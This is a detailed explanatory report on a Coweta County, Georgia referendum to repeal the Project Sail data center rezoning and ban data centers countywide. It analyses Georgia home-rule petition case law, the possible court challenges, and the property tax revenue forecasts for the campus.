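The justices unanimously rejected this reading on 7 February 2023. The part about voters refers to local acts "or ordinances, resolutions, or regulations adopted pursuant to subparagraph (a)". Under the county's interpretation, the words after "local acts" would have no effect, and courts try to give every part of a constitution some meaning. The resolutions about the spaceport land were ordinary county measures under subparagraph (a), so voters could repeal them.

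The county also warned of an endless cycle in which commissioners passed a measure, voters repealed it and commissioners passed it again. McMillian thought this unlikely, reasoning that elected officials would not routinely defy their voters and pointing to the once-a-year limit on referendums. She wrote that the court had to follow the text in any case.

Justice Charlie Bethel, joined by Chief Justice Michael Boggs, agreed with the result but had serious doubts about it. Bethel accepted that the court had chosen the most plausible reading, but he found the paragraph badly drafted and was not convinced that voters in 1966 had meant to open almost every county decision to a referendum. He also expected people to use the ruling against zoning decisions, as they did in McIntosh and then in Coweta.

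Bethel also worried about the expense. ACCG (2022), which represents Georgia's 159 counties, had warned the court in a brief that its members would have to find staff, equipment and polling places for a new category of election.

The ruling applies to counties. In *Kemp v. City of Claxton*, a 1998 case about a similar law for cities, the court held that residents could use a petition only to change a city's charter, the document that sets up its government. The justices acknowledged in 2023 that the two decisions were in tension but did not decide whether to overrule *Kemp*. If a city in Coweta ever annexes a data center site and approves the project, city residents would have trouble using a petition to reverse that approval unless the court overrules *Kemp*.

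The Camden vote had a practical effect even before the court ruled, because Union Carbide withdrew from the sale after the election, according to News From The States' *Camden County spaceport dream scuttled by Georgia Supreme Court ruling*. The county could not build on land it did not own, and after losing in court, it had no way around the vote.

### Sapelo Island's zoning

The McIntosh County case is closer to Coweta's because it was about zoning. It began in Hogg Hummock, a small community on Sapelo Island. Most of its longtime residents are Gullah Geechee, descendants of enslaved West Africans who kept much of their culture. In September 2023, county commissioners raised the maximum house size there from 1,400 square feet to 3,000. Residents feared that wealthy buyers would build large vacation homes and that rising property taxes would then force them to leave.

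They modeled their petition on Camden's, according to The Current GA's *Ga. Supreme Court upholds citizens' right to vote to repeal Sapelo zoning* (2025). McIntosh is a smaller county, so they needed signatures from 20% of registered voters. The Boston Globe (2024) reported that election officials verified more than 1,800 signatures, enough to pass.

Organizers filed a petition on 9 July 2024 for a vote on whether to repeal "the Action of the Board of Commissioners" that had amended the zoning rules for the district. The county sued Probate Judge Harold Webster on 22 July, before he had ruled on the petition. He approved it the next day and set the election for 1 October.

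On 25 September, a superior court judge ruled for the county and stopped that election, after more than 800 people had cast early ballots. The same court later barred the county from applying the new size limit while the residents appealed.

The Supreme Court had rejected Camden's argument that petitions apply only to local acts, so McIntosh County argued instead that zoning was a special case. The constitution grants zoning power in a separate paragraph, Paragraph IV, and the county said that zoning ordinances therefore did not come from the home-rule power and could not be the subject of a home-rule petition. Its attorney also argued that state law has its own process for adopting and repealing zoning ordinances, according to ABC News' *Georgia county says slave descendants can't use referendum to challenge rezoning*.

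On 30 September 2025 the Supreme Court of Georgia (2025) unanimously ruled for the residents. Justice Ellington's opinion worked through three versions of the constitution:

- The 1966 amendment gave counties an express power to enact zoning ordinances and kept zoning out of the home-rule procedure.
- The 1976 constitution still gave counties a separate power to enact zoning ordinances, but it dropped the language that had kept zoning out of home rule.
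- The 1983 constitution, which is still in force, says that counties may "exercise the power of zoning" but no longer gives them a separate power to enact ordinances for that purpose.

The court concluded that a county must now use its home-rule power to turn a zoning decision into an ordinance. If commissioners adopt an ordinance under that power, voters can petition to repeal it.

The list of subjects excluded from home-rule petitions supported this conclusion. The drafters expressly excluded eminent domain, which, like zoning, has its own paragraph in the constitution. They could have excluded zoning in the same way but did not.

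The court said that the state's zoning law sets minimum procedures and does not remove counties' authority over zoning. However, the McIntosh ordinance changed the rules for a whole district, and no court has yet decided whether the ruling also covers the rezoning of a single site such as Project Sail's.

McIntosh voted on 20 January 2026, more than 15 months after the original date. The repeal won by more than five to one on a turnout of 19%, according to The Current GA (2026).

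Similar turnout in Coweta would mean roughly 19,000 to 21,000 voters, based on the size of the electorate used to set the signature threshold. The yes side would then need about 10,000 votes, fewer than the 11,065 certified petition signers. Some signers will not vote, and a $17 billion project may draw more voters than a question about house sizes on a small island. But in a low-turnout election, the signers could nearly decide the result if most of them voted yes.

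The McIntosh result was clear, but the two sides disagreed about its effect. Lawyers for the residents said that repealing the commissioners' rule change had restored the old 1,400-square-foot limit. The commission's chairwoman, Kate Pontello Karwacki, argued that the repeal had removed all limits on development in Hogg Hummock, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters side with Gullah Geechee in Sapelo Island zoning referendum* (2026).

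Commissioners acted as though the area needed new zoning. A judge's order and then a county moratorium blocked construction while they worked on it. By then, the zoning litigation, which included the referendum fight and a separate civil rights suit by residents, had cost taxpayers more than $500,000. A judge dismissed the civil rights suit in the spring, partly because the residents had missed a 30-day deadline for challenging the county's zoning procedures, according to The Current GA's *Sapelo civil rights case against McIntosh dismissed* (2026). The Coweta residents suing over Project Sail filed their case 28 days after the Board's vote.

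On 6 August 2026 the McIntosh commissioners voted 3-1 to limit houses to 1,550 square feet, plus a porch of up to 400. That is about half the size they had allowed in 2023. Nine people spoke against the ordinance at the hearing and nobody spoke for it, according to The Current GA's *McIntosh adopts zoning for Sapelo's Gullah Geechee neighborhood* (2026). Some saw loopholes for larger houses, and others wanted the county to work more closely with residents before deciding.

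The disagreement over what the repeal restored could come up in Coweta too. Swope's view that the Project Sail land would return to Rural Conservation is the natural reading, and it matches what the Sapelo residents' lawyers argued. If Atlas or the county took Karwacki's view, they could claim the tract had no zoning. The data center ban might not cover the tract in that case, because it works through the county's zoning districts. The Board could remove the doubt by rezoning the land to Rural Conservation after the vote.

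## Whether a yes vote would survive in court

A yes vote would change the law, but landowners or the county could still ask a judge to set aside all or part of the change. Georgia's Supreme Court has ruled that voters can use a home-rule petition to repeal a zoning ordinance. Its rulings in the Camden and McIntosh cases did not decide whether voters can repeal the rezoning of a single site, and neither case involved a countywide ban on a type of business.

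As of early December 2026, Atlas, Prologis and the county were not publicly known to have sued over the election. A challenger could go to superior court before 12 January or wait for the result. When asked to intervene before a result, one judge declined to stop Camden's vote, while another halted McIntosh's after early voting had begun. The county clearly has standing to sue because, as Ellington reasoned, the vote could repeal an ordinance that regulates property in its territory. Atlas also has an obvious interest because it owns the land at stake.

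### The residents' suit

The one known lawsuit is the residents' challenge to the April rezoning. The plaintiffs include owners of adjoining land and Steve Swope, the campaign organizer, and they also want the court to prohibit the campus, according to The Citizen. No court has ruled on these claims:

- The county's comprehensive plan did not call for industry on the site.
- Atlas's first regional review form put the site outside any significant groundwater recharge area, though state maps show part of it inside one.
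- Atlas changed its request from light industrial to full industrial zoning in January 2026, which should have triggered a new regional review.
- Commissioners communicated improperly with the developers and treated residents differently during the process.

WSB-TV reported another allegation that earlier plans failed to address as much as 103 acres of wetland. The three commissioners who voted for the rezoning declined to comment because of the case.

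Many suits by neighbors fail before a judge considers the merits. Murchison reported that a judge dismissed a case over a battery storage site in College Park because the neighbors had missed the 30-day deadline. The Coweta plaintiffs met that deadline. Neighbors can also lack standing. In *The Stuttering Foundation of America, Inc. v. Glynn County*, the trial court found that an office tenant had no standing to oppose a rezoning in its own complex, but owners of land next to Project Sail have a more direct stake than that tenant did.

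A yes vote that took effect would leave the judge in the residents' suit with little to decide. Miriam Gutman, a lawyer for Sapelo Island residents, expected the McIntosh vote to end some of her clients' claims in the same way. If the Coweta residents won their suit first, there would be no rezoning left for voters to repeal, and any later dispute would be mainly about the ban.

### Can voters repeal the rezoning of one site?

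An opponent of the repeal could argue as follows:

1. Voters can repeal only the ordinances, resolutions and regulations that commissioners adopt under their home-rule power to make laws.
2. When commissioners decide one owner's application, they apply existing standards to particular facts, as a judge would. They do not make law.
3. The Project Sail rezoning was therefore not a law, and voters cannot repeal it.

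The first premise follows from the Camden and McIntosh rulings. *Diversified Holdings, LLP v. City of Suwanee* supports the second. In that case, Grant (2017) treated the city's refusal to rezone 30 undeveloped acres as "an adjudicative decision", made by a local body in an administrative role.

The Supreme Court applied that idea again in 2026, in a case about 158 acres in Newton County. It dismissed the developers' appeal because they had appealed directly instead of asking permission first, according to The Covington News' *Supreme Court dismisses zoning case against Newton County*. In a separate opinion, Justice Bethel called the statutes confusing and suggested that the legislature might clarify them, the law firm Hall Booth Smith noted.

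But both cases were about how to appeal, and in both the local government had refused a rezoning, which left the zoning map unchanged. Georgia courts called rezonings legislative for decades, and the 2017 decision did not expressly overrule those earlier rulings. *Zoning and Land Use Law*, a survey for Georgia lawyers, classifies the approval of a rezoning as legislative because it amends the zoning ordinance and map "with respect to a specific parcel."

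The Camden case also helps the petitioners. Voters there repealed resolutions about one contract for a single tract, so a petition can be used to repeal a measure that covers only one property. But those resolutions concerned the county's own purchase, not a ruling on a private owner's application.

In the McIntosh case, Ellington did not distinguish between large and small areas, although the ordinance covered a whole district. A court could extend Ellington's reasoning to Project Sail without much difficulty, but it would have to decide what to do about the Suwanee case.

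This objection applies only to the repeal. The ban would change the text of the zoning code for the whole county, which is much closer to what McIntosh voters did.

If a court struck down the repeal, it would then have to decide whether the ban could stand alone. Some ordinances include a severability clause, which keeps the valid parts in force. The *Savannah data center moratorium ordinance* provides for both severability and vested rights, but Coweta's ballot question mentions neither. The repeal and the ban can work independently, which favors keeping whichever is valid. But voters will have approved both with a single answer, so nobody will know whether the ban would have passed alone.

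The Town of Tyrone's *Microsoft Data Center Project Information* (2026), a web page about a campus that the town's council approved in 2024, states that Georgia law "does not allow zoning decisions to be decided by referendum". That is wrong for counties after the McIntosh ruling. It is closer to right for Tyrone, in neighboring Fayette County, because the Supreme Court's *Kemp* decision limits petitions in cities to changing the city charter.

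### What zoning would the repeal leave?

A court might also have to decide what rules apply to the Project Sail land once the rezoning is repealed. The two sides in McIntosh County disagreed on the same question. The county argued that no limit on house sizes would remain, because its code says that repealing an ordinance does "not revive" any earlier one. County Attorney Ad Poppell cited that section before the vote, according to The Current GA's *As McIntosh votes on zoning, Sapelo's future is unclear* (2026).

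Dana Braun, the residents' lawyer, replied that the code permits only the uses it authorizes. If the old zoning did not return, he said, nobody could build anything until commissioners adopted new rules.

No court settled the point. The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026) reported that after the vote one commissioner, Roger Lotson, worried that someone would claim there was no zoning and apply to build a 4,000-square-foot house.

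A developer in Coweta could make Poppell's argument if the county's code has a similar clause. The argument fits Coweta less well because McIntosh voters repealed an amendment to the text of a zoning district, while Coweta voters would cancel the rezoning of a tract from one district to another. The text of the Rural Conservation district has stayed in the code throughout.

### Do the notice and hearing rules bind voters?

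Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law sets minimum steps for local governments that change their zoning. They must hold a public hearing and advertise it in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days beforehand. If commissioners skip these steps, a landowner can ask a court to throw out the zoning change.

Jones County, in central Georgia, took that risk seriously enough to rescind its data center rules in November 2025. The rules, adopted on 16 September, limited data centers to certain commercial properties and banned cryptocurrency facilities. Commissioners rescinded them because the county had not advertised the change early enough. Commissioner Sam Kitchens said the error could have exposed the county to lawsuits from data center developers, GPB reported. The county planned to adopt the rules again with proper notice and passed a 90-day moratorium in the meantime.

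A challenger in Coweta could argue that the same law applies here. The referendum would amend the zoning code and undo a rezoning. State law requires a hearing before either, and neither the petition nor the election includes one. The challenger could also cite the McIntosh opinion, under which the state law does not affect an ordinance's validity "so long as it is enacted in accordance with" the minimum procedures.

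The petitioners have two good replies. First, the law's requirements apply to "final legislative action" by a local government, and on 12 January the voters, not the Board, will act. Second, the petition procedure comes from the constitution, which outranks a statute and has its own rules for public notice. Ellington described the petition as a "unique constitutional procedure" and did not list a hearing among its requirements.

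The challenger could answer that the constitution also lets the legislature set zoning procedures and regulate how counties use their home-rule power. But those clauses are about the power of the county's governing authority, so the challenger would also have to argue that they let the legislature impose a hearing requirement on voters.

The McIntosh ruling allowed a zoning referendum to go ahead despite the Zoning Procedures Law, but the court did not rule on a claim that a zoning change made by voters was void because there had been no hearing. McIntosh voters also only repealed existing law, whereas Coweta's question would add a prohibition to the code.

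Court rulings on temporary moratoriums offer the petitioners little help, because Coweta's ban has no end date. Georgia's Supreme Court once excused a city's billboard moratorium from the notice rules because it was temporary and so not final legislative action, according to *Current Legal Issues in Zoning*, a guide by land-use lawyers.

In a passage on why a planning commission can only make recommendations, another guide, *Administrative Hearings And Procedures*, states that only a county's board of commissioners may make legislative zoning decisions. The passage does not discuss home-rule petitions, so it does not settle whether a referendum is allowed, though the statement seems to rule one out when read alone.

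If a court voided the changes for lack of a hearing, the Board could adopt them itself with proper notice, as Jones County planned to do with its rules. The Board would need three votes to adopt them.

### Vested rights

An owner who proved a vested right could finish a particular project under the old rules. That would not invalidate the referendum, and the ban would still apply to everyone else.

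Georgia's main test comes from *Barker v. County of Forsyth*, a 1981 decision that later courts keep quoting. An owner without a permit has to show four things:

- The zoning at the time allowed the project.
- Zoning officials gave assurances.
- The owner therefore expected to get a building permit.
- The owner relied on that expectation and spent enough money to make a substantial change in position.

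A building permit also gives its holder a vested right, even if the holder hasn't spent a substantial amount, according to the lawyers' guide *Vested Rights, Grandfathering, And Moratoria*. Applying for a permit can be enough if the use is lawful when the application is filed. Billboard companies won a case against Fulton County on that basis in 2011, according to *Zoning & Land Use in Georgia*.

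To see how the rules work, suppose the county rezoned three owners' properties for data centers last spring, and voters then ban data centers.

**The owner with only a rezoning** paid $10 million for the land, has spent nothing on it since, and probably has no vested right. In *Cannon v. Clayton County*, the Supreme Court of Georgia protected owners who had spent money "in addition to paying the purchase price" and had received assurances about a permit. In *Meeks v. City of Buford*, the owners relied on a density variance that the city had granted more than 15 years earlier. They had not spent significant money in reliance on it since buying the land, and the court distinguished them from the owners in *Cannon*.

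**The owner who has spent heavily** paid $4 million for engineering and site work after the county's zoning director said a permit would follow. This owner has a good case but must prove that the director gave that assurance. In a dispute over land in Forsyth County, the Court of Appeals held in 2021 that a landowner named Carson had vested rights because of his purchase, his spending and officials' assurances (recounted in McFadden 2023, *Carson v. Brown*). The Supreme Court of Georgia found that the lower court was wrong to treat a March 2016 discussion with an official as an assurance.

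An owner with a building permit can build if the county issued the permit lawfully. In *Union County v. CGP* (2003), the developer had no right to finish the subdivision because the permit violated a flood control ordinance, according to *Vested Rights And Nonconforming Uses*.

Tyrone also overstates the law on its web page, where it tells residents that once a zoning approval is granted, "legal rights are vested" and local governments cannot revoke it. Georgia courts require more than approval. The town may still be right that Microsoft is safe. The company has bought the land and submitted a site plan, and if it has also spent a good deal in reliance on the town's decision, the spending and assurances would protect it.

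### Where Project Sail stands

Based on public information, Project Sail's position is closest to that of an owner who has only a rezoning. News coverage mentions no building permit or construction. The amounts Atlas and Prologis have spent since April are not public.

Both companies had clearly spent money on consultants, plans and an economic study before then. They spent it to obtain the rezoning, so they would struggle to argue that they were relying on it, and only later spending fits the *Barker* test easily.

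The companies have a better argument about assurances. In *Spalding County v. East Enterprises*, the Supreme Court of Georgia protected a mobile home developer who had relied on a rezoning and spent substantial sums. According to a 2005 summary by the Georgia Court of Appeals, one commissioner had assured the developer about the zoning, and the commissioners had informally approved the development plan. Coweta's Board approved Project Sail by a formal vote, with conditions on the number and size of the buildings. If the companies have since spent heavily on that design, the case would be a useful precedent for them.

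Atlas and Prologis would also have to show which of them spent the money, because the handover from Atlas to Prologis was still not final after the rezoning, according to Baxtel's *Prologis*, a data center directory entry. In *BBC Land & Development, Inc. v. Butts County*, the court discussed whether vested rights pass to a buyer with the land and stressed that they arise from what "the owner of the rights" has spent or committed. On that reasoning, Prologis might not be able to rely on Atlas's earlier spending after a sale, and Atlas might not be able to rely on money that Prologis spent as a prospective buyer.

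The position could change before the vote if a developer files a complete permit application by 12 January and claims the protection that the billboard companies won. The claim's success would depend on whether the Industrial district allows a data center without further approval and whether the county's current pause affects permits.

The residents' lawsuit is another risk for the companies. If a judge finds the April rezoning unlawful, a court could apply the reasoning of the Union County case and refuse to protect money the companies spent in reliance on the rezoning.

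CyrusOne would face the same test over Project Peach. The company will have had its zoning for about 21 months by the vote, but *Meeks* suggests that having zoning for a long time does not help by itself. CyrusOne's spending, permits and dealings with county officials would matter more.

### Would the repeal be a taking?

The federal and state constitutions require a government to pay when it takes private property. An owner who claims that the government has in effect taken property without paying can sue for inverse condemnation. Atlas could argue that the rezoning made its land much more valuable and that the county would owe it for the value lost through the repeal.

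Loss of value alone seldom wins a takings case. A regulation that leaves land with no economic use is usually a taking. In other cases, federal courts weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The Project Sail tract would go back to the zoning it had until 7 April 2026, which allows farming and scattered housing, after about nine months as Industrial. Atlas bought or held the land while it was still rural, and its expectation of building a data center depended on the rezoning it later won.

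Georgia's courts have also narrowed the state claim. In *Diversified Holdings, LLP v. City of Suwanee*, the Supreme Court of Georgia held that an owner cannot win an inverse condemnation case just by showing that a zoning rule does not substantially advance a public purpose. That argument falls under due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary government action. The court treated the owner's claim as a due process claim because the owner wanted the land rezoned for apartments and did not seek damages, according to the property law blog post *Georgia no true taking challenge to city's refusal to rezone* (2017).

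An owner who challenges existing zoning on due process grounds must meet a demanding test. In the Newton County case, Judge Chevada McCamy wrote in August 2025 that the developers had to show that the zoning caused them a significant detriment and had "an insubstantial relationship to the public interest." She added that, under Georgia precedent, proof that land would be worth more after a rezoning "borders on being irrelevant."

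A successful takings claim usually leads to compensation, so the county might have to pay while the land stayed rural. A due process claim attacks the zoning itself, and if it succeeds, the local government usually has to decide again. Similarly, in a data center dispute in South Fulton, a developer sued over a rezoning denial, both sides agreed to a new vote, and a judge ordered the city to hold it by 24 March 2026, according to Capital B (2026).

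Atlas could also sue in federal court. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Knick v. Township of Scott* gave Georgia owners a federal claim that the state court had denied them in the Suwanee case (Galloway and Jones, *Zoning and Land Use Law*, 2020). *Knick* makes it easier to get such a claim before a judge, but the owner still has to prove a taking.

Under state law, an owner normally has to apply to the local government before suing over zoning, so that officials have a chance to fix the problem. *Zoning Issues Facing Metro City And County Attorneys* cites another Suwanee landowner, who sued without seeking a special use permit. After a yes vote, Atlas could argue that applying would be pointless because the code wouldn't allow data centers anywhere. The county could reply that the Board can still amend the code.

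### Can a county ban a lawful business from all its land?

The ban raises a different issue from the repeal because it would also cover land that is already Industrial. A developer could argue that zoning has to serve the public interest, and that a complete ban on a lawful use is arbitrary when narrower rules could deal with its effects. The developer would add that a county can separate data centers from homes and schools, but has less reason to exclude them from industrial land where it allows other large, noisy buildings.

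Coweta's own ordinance is good evidence for the point about narrower rules. In July 2026, staff for the town of Tyrone compared data center ordinances from around Georgia across 15 areas of impact. Coweta's covered all 15, more than any other ordinance compared.

Under the test applied in McCamy, however, a court considers how badly the zoning hurts the owner and whether it has a substantial connection to the public interest, not whether the county chose the least restrictive rule. Owners of Industrial land in Coweta could still build factories or warehouses, so many would find it hard to prove a significant detriment. Residents have also given ordinary zoning reasons for limiting data centers, including noise, traffic, generator exhaust and demands on water and power. A challenger would probably do best with a site far from homes, where those reasons are weakest.

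Counties seem unsure whether they can legally ban data centers. In Athens-Clarke County, Commissioner Melissa Link asked the county attorney whether the government could ban them outright. Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that this was unclear, but that the county could adopt rules strict enough to make development much less likely. Athens-Clarke adopted regulations instead of a ban in April 2026. Fayetteville took the legal risk of a citywide ban, but its decision doesn't establish that a court would uphold one.

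These limits also apply when voters act by petition. The constitution gives counties power to adopt "clearly reasonable" ordinances, and a court could hold a voter-adopted amendment to the same standard. The McIntosh ruling did not decide whether every zoning rule voters adopt is valid.

A statewide law on where data centers can go might also override Coweta's ban, because the home-rule paragraph excludes any subject the legislature has preempted "or may hereafter preempt". That law could face its own legal challenge, because Ellington also wrote that the constitution's separate grant of zoning power limits how far the legislature can restrict local zoning.

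## Tax revenue and jobs

Supporters of Project Sail argue mainly from money. Revenue was "number one" among Commissioner Jeff Fisher's reasons for approving the rezoning, he said in an interview for The Citizen's *Why Jeff Fisher Voted for the Project Sail Data Center*. He estimates that the finished campus could pay the county and its schools more than $100 million a year in property tax. The argument has four premises:

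1. Prologis will build the campus at the promised scale.
2. The campus will keep a high taxable value.
3. The county and the schools will keep the money.
4. The money will exceed what the campus costs the public.

The developer's forecast shows very low public costs, which would have to be many times higher to change the result. It is much harder to know whether companies will build all nine buildings and keep buying expensive new servers for them.

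### How the forecasts changed

Atlas's first forecast of the project's tax revenue was about ten times too high. The company's filing of 31 December 2024 predicted nearly $1.6 billion a year. The county expected only about $112 million in revenue for all of fiscal 2025, WSB-TV reported. After The Atlanta Journal-Constitution questioned the number, an amended filing lowered the forecast to about $163 million. Atlas executive Jonathon Ward had told the newspaper that the county did the calculation, but he later acknowledged that Atlas had done it.

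In May 2025 Prologis vice president Kent Mason put the project's tax revenue at $1.3 billion over 21 years, or about $62 million a year, according to DeSmog. By August a consultant for Atlas was promising more than $100 million a year, and Prologis cited $100 million a year before the April 2026 vote. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *A new group steps in to develop $17B Project Sail data center* (2025) reported a Prologis estimate of $100 million over ten years, which doesn't match any of the other figures and may be a misstatement of the annual one.

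The $62 million and the $100 million can both come from the same forecast. Prologis paid for Economic Impact Group's *Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2025), a study by a Georgia consulting firm, and supplied its description of the campus. These are its results for the county and the schools combined:

| | 21-year total | Average per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue before any tax break | $1,811 million | $86 million |
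| Assumed tax break | $488 million | $23 million |
| Added cost of public services | $13 million | $0.6 million |
| Net gain | $1,310 million | $62 million |

Mason's $1.3 billion matches the net gain, although he published it four months before the study's date. The $100 million is closer to annual revenue before the tax break once all nine buildings are open, which averages about $107 million. Both figures are defensible, but the $100 million doesn't account for the tax break or the slow start, and the net gain over the first five years is only about $45 million in total.

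The forecast is also in future dollars, which will buy less than today's. Using a discount rate of 8% a year, Economic Impact Group calculated that the 21 years of payments have a present value of about $444 million, meaning that sum today would be worth as much as all the payments.

The study also explains most of the gap between the $17 billion and $112 billion investment figures. Each building would start with $174 million of real property and about $1.9 billion of equipment, so building and filling all nine would cost about $19 billion. That is fairly close to Atlas's $17 billion, though Atlas's figure was for an earlier plan with 13 buildings. Economic Impact Group assumed that owners would replace the servers every four years, at prices rising 3% a year. These repeated purchases bring the total to $112 billion, though the campus would never hold that much property at one time.

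### What one building would pay

Georgia counties tax property on its assessed value, which is 40% of market value. They set rates in mills, each equal to $1 of tax per $1,000 of assessed value. For 2026, the commissioners proposed a total county rate of 7.872 mills, including charges for fire protection and other services (The Citizen, *Coweta Announces Property Tax Increase and Public Hearings*, 2026). The school board kept its rate at 15 mills (The Citizen, *Coweta County School Board Maintains Local Tax Rate at 15.00 Mills*, 2026). The two rates total 22.872 mills.

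Take one Project Sail building, with $174 million of real property and $1,925 million of equipment. If the county taxed everything at its purchase price, the calculation would be:

- Market value: $174 million + $1,925 million = $2,099 million
- Assessed value: 40% of $2,099 million = $839.6 million
- Yearly tax: $839.6 million × 0.022872 = $19.2 million

The building would seldom generate that much tax, because equipment loses taxable value as it ages. The next table shows the tax if the county values the equipment at half its purchase price, and the tax if the equipment is completely exempt.

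| Value of the equipment for tax | County | Schools | Total per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full purchase price | $6.61 million | $12.59 million | $19.20 million |
| Half the purchase price | $3.58 million | $6.82 million | $10.40 million |
| Zero, because of a tax break | $0.55 million | $1.04 million | $1.59 million |

At half value, nine buildings would generate about $94 million a year in taxes, so $100 million a year is a reasonable estimate for a finished campus with fairly new equipment and no tax break. Of the $94 million, the county would receive about $32 million, or 29% of its 2025 revenue, and the schools would receive about $61 million, or 19% of their $324.8 million operating budget, a figure from The Citizen's *Coweta County School Board Approves Budget for 2026-27 School Year* (2026).

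That much money could noticeably lower other people's taxes. According to county figures, one mill raises about $10.9 million, which implies a tax base of about $10.9 billion in assessed value. The nine buildings would add about $4.1 billion. If the commissioners and the school board used all the new money for tax relief, they could cut their rates by roughly a quarter. The owner of a $400,000 house would then save about $1,000 a year, before exemptions.

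Fisher wants data center revenue to pay for roads, public safety and schools. He also wants a conservation program to buy and reforest land, and he thinks it would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Revenue spent on these purposes would not be available to lower taxes.

### Would Prologis build all of it?

The April approval allows nine buildings but does not require anyone to build them. Economic Impact Group assumed the last one would open in the ninth year. It also modeled a 972 MW campus, about 8% larger than the 900 MW Prologis has usually cited.

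Neil Sullivan doubted that timetable in The Citizen's *The Data Center Lottery Ticket* (2026), a reply to Fisher. He argued that most large construction projects miss their early schedules, so the nine buildings will probably not all be running by year ten, "if ever." He also pointed out that the developer's forecast for year ten falls from about $100 million to $72 million after costs. The assumed tax break accounts for nearly all of the difference.

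If Prologis stopped after five buildings, the campus would still bring in about $52 million a year in taxes with its equipment at half value. Chad Caldwell, who runs a paving company and supports the project, told the AJC that even half the promised revenue would be "a tremendous amount of taxes."

### Would the campus keep its value?

Equipment would make up more than 90% of each building's initial cost, so tax revenue would depend far more on the servers than on the buildings themselves. Economic Impact Group forecasts that revenue will swing widely as servers age and owners replace them. In the last three years of its forecast, revenue before the tax break falls from $129 million to $87 million, then rises to $146 million. The county and the schools would have to save money in high-revenue years or risk budget cuts when revenue falls.

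The forecast also depends on owners replacing their servers every four years at prices that rise 3% a year. If they kept servers longer, the equipment would spend more years at a low taxable value. If prices stayed flat, revenue in the final year would be well under $100 million.

Sullivan suspects that future equipment will be smaller and cheaper. He compared his first IBM computer, which cost more than $2,000 and took up half his desk, with the two laptops and a tablet he now carries in a backpack. The comparison is imperfect, because data center companies have so far responded to cheaper computing by buying much more of it. But they may no longer want to fill this campus in 15 years. Lynn McKee, who directs Georgia State University's commercial real estate program, said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* (2026) that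 nobody knows what a data center built to today's standards would be worth in five or ten years.

### What other campuses pay

The best evidence that data centers can greatly increase local tax revenue comes from Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. Some counties there have cut residents' property tax rates because of the revenue. Georgia's data center campuses are newer, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that the promised surge in tax revenue had not fully arrived by January 2026.

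The data center company QTS is building one of the state's largest campuses in neighboring Fayette County. The multibillion-dollar project had one finished building, an AI facility for Microsoft, and was paying $1.2 million a year in property tax, up from $36,000 in 2021. Niki Vanderslice, who heads the county's development authority, expected the community to start benefiting in 2027 or 2028. Results from those years will be a much better test of the Coweta forecast than the payments so far.

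QTS officials have called another of the company's campuses, a four-building site in Atlanta, a multibillion-dollar investment, but Fulton County values it at about $223 million. At Coweta's tax rates, that valuation would yield about $2 million a year. Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development authority, believes Fulton greatly undervalues data centers. The county's chief appraiser replied that its commercial assessments meet state standards. If Coweta's assessors valued Project Sail the same way, the forecast would be far too high.

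A planned $630 million data center in Marietta, northwest of Atlanta, is a more encouraging comparison. City officials expect more than $5 million in property tax in its first operating year, or about $8 million for each $1 billion invested. That is close to the roughly $9 million that Coweta's rates would produce for each $1 billion of taxable value, but it is also a projection.

Prologis's half-built campus in Hutto, Texas, has paid about $2.4 million. Opponents can fairly contrast that with $100 million a year, and it shows how little a campus can bring in during construction. But it is a poor guide to revenue from a finished campus, because an unfinished one holds few of the servers that would make up most of its taxable value. The Hutto campus is also planned to be smaller than Project Sail, and Texas has its own tax rates and valuation rules.

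### Would the county and schools keep the money?

Local authorities in Georgia can offer a developer an abatement, which reduces its property tax for a set period. Economic Impact Group assumed a ten-year abatement on all equipment in each building, starting at 100% and falling by ten percentage points a year. Prologis's forecast includes this abatement, which would cost the county $161 million and the schools $327 million. Coweta is not publicly known to have agreed to an abatement.

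Refusing the abatement would raise the average net gain from $62 million to about $86 million a year, if Prologis still built the campus. Companies can probably manage without such help. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it would no longer seek local tax breaks. McKee said of data centers that "you would be stupid to give away a bunch of your real estate taxes," because tax revenue is the main thing they offer a community.

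Project Sail's assumed abatement is also generous by local standards. University of Georgia researchers averaged data from four metro Atlanta campuses and found that a typical one produces about 4.8 times as much tax revenue as it is excused from paying. Project Sail's ratio would be about 2.7 counting only the tax paid, or 3.7 counting revenue before the abatement.

A cut in state aid could also offset some of the schools' gain. As a district's property wealth grows, Georgia's school funding formula reduces state aid by roughly what a five-mill local tax on the added property would raise. Coweta's school rate is 15 mills, so the reduction could offset up to about a third of the schools' new revenue. Economic Impact Group's tables do not show this reduction.

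### The state sales tax exemption

Georgia also exempts large data centers' equipment from state sales tax. The exemption does not reduce the property tax that Project Sail would owe Coweta. If all the equipment for one Project Sail building qualified, the state would give up about $77 million at its 4% sales tax rate.

In early 2026 the governor's budget office raised its estimate of the exemption's cost for that fiscal year from $327 million to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). University of Georgia researchers estimated that about 70% of the state's data center projects would have come without the exemption.

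State Senator Matt Brass, a Republican who lives near the Project Sail site, voted to create the exemption in 2018 but led an effort in 2026 to end it for future projects. The local opposition "probably flipped me 100% on the issue," he said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). His bill passed the Senate, but the exemption was still intact when the regular session ended in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* (2026). A Democratic senator's bill to end the exemption earlier, in 2027, also failed, according to Metro Atlanta Chamber's *2026 Sine Die Report* (2026). Sullivan wrote in July that Brass had tried again to limit the incentives during a special session.

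The exemption therefore appears to remain in force. It is due to expire on 31 December 2031, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Atlas's first filing gave the end of 2036 as the completion date, so the companies would have to buy much of the equipment, and nearly all the replacements, after the exemption ends. They would owe sales tax on those purchases unless the legislature extends the exemption. The January vote will not affect it.

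### Would the revenue exceed the costs?

Economic Impact Group estimated that extra public services would cost an average of about $600,000 a year. It expected the project to bring only 75 new households and 49 schoolchildren, and based the estimate on current county spending per resident and school spending per student. That method can leave out costs created by the campus itself, such as firefighting equipment for very large buildings or road repairs after years of construction. Even at ten times the estimate, the cost would be about $6 million a year, a small part of the forecast revenue.

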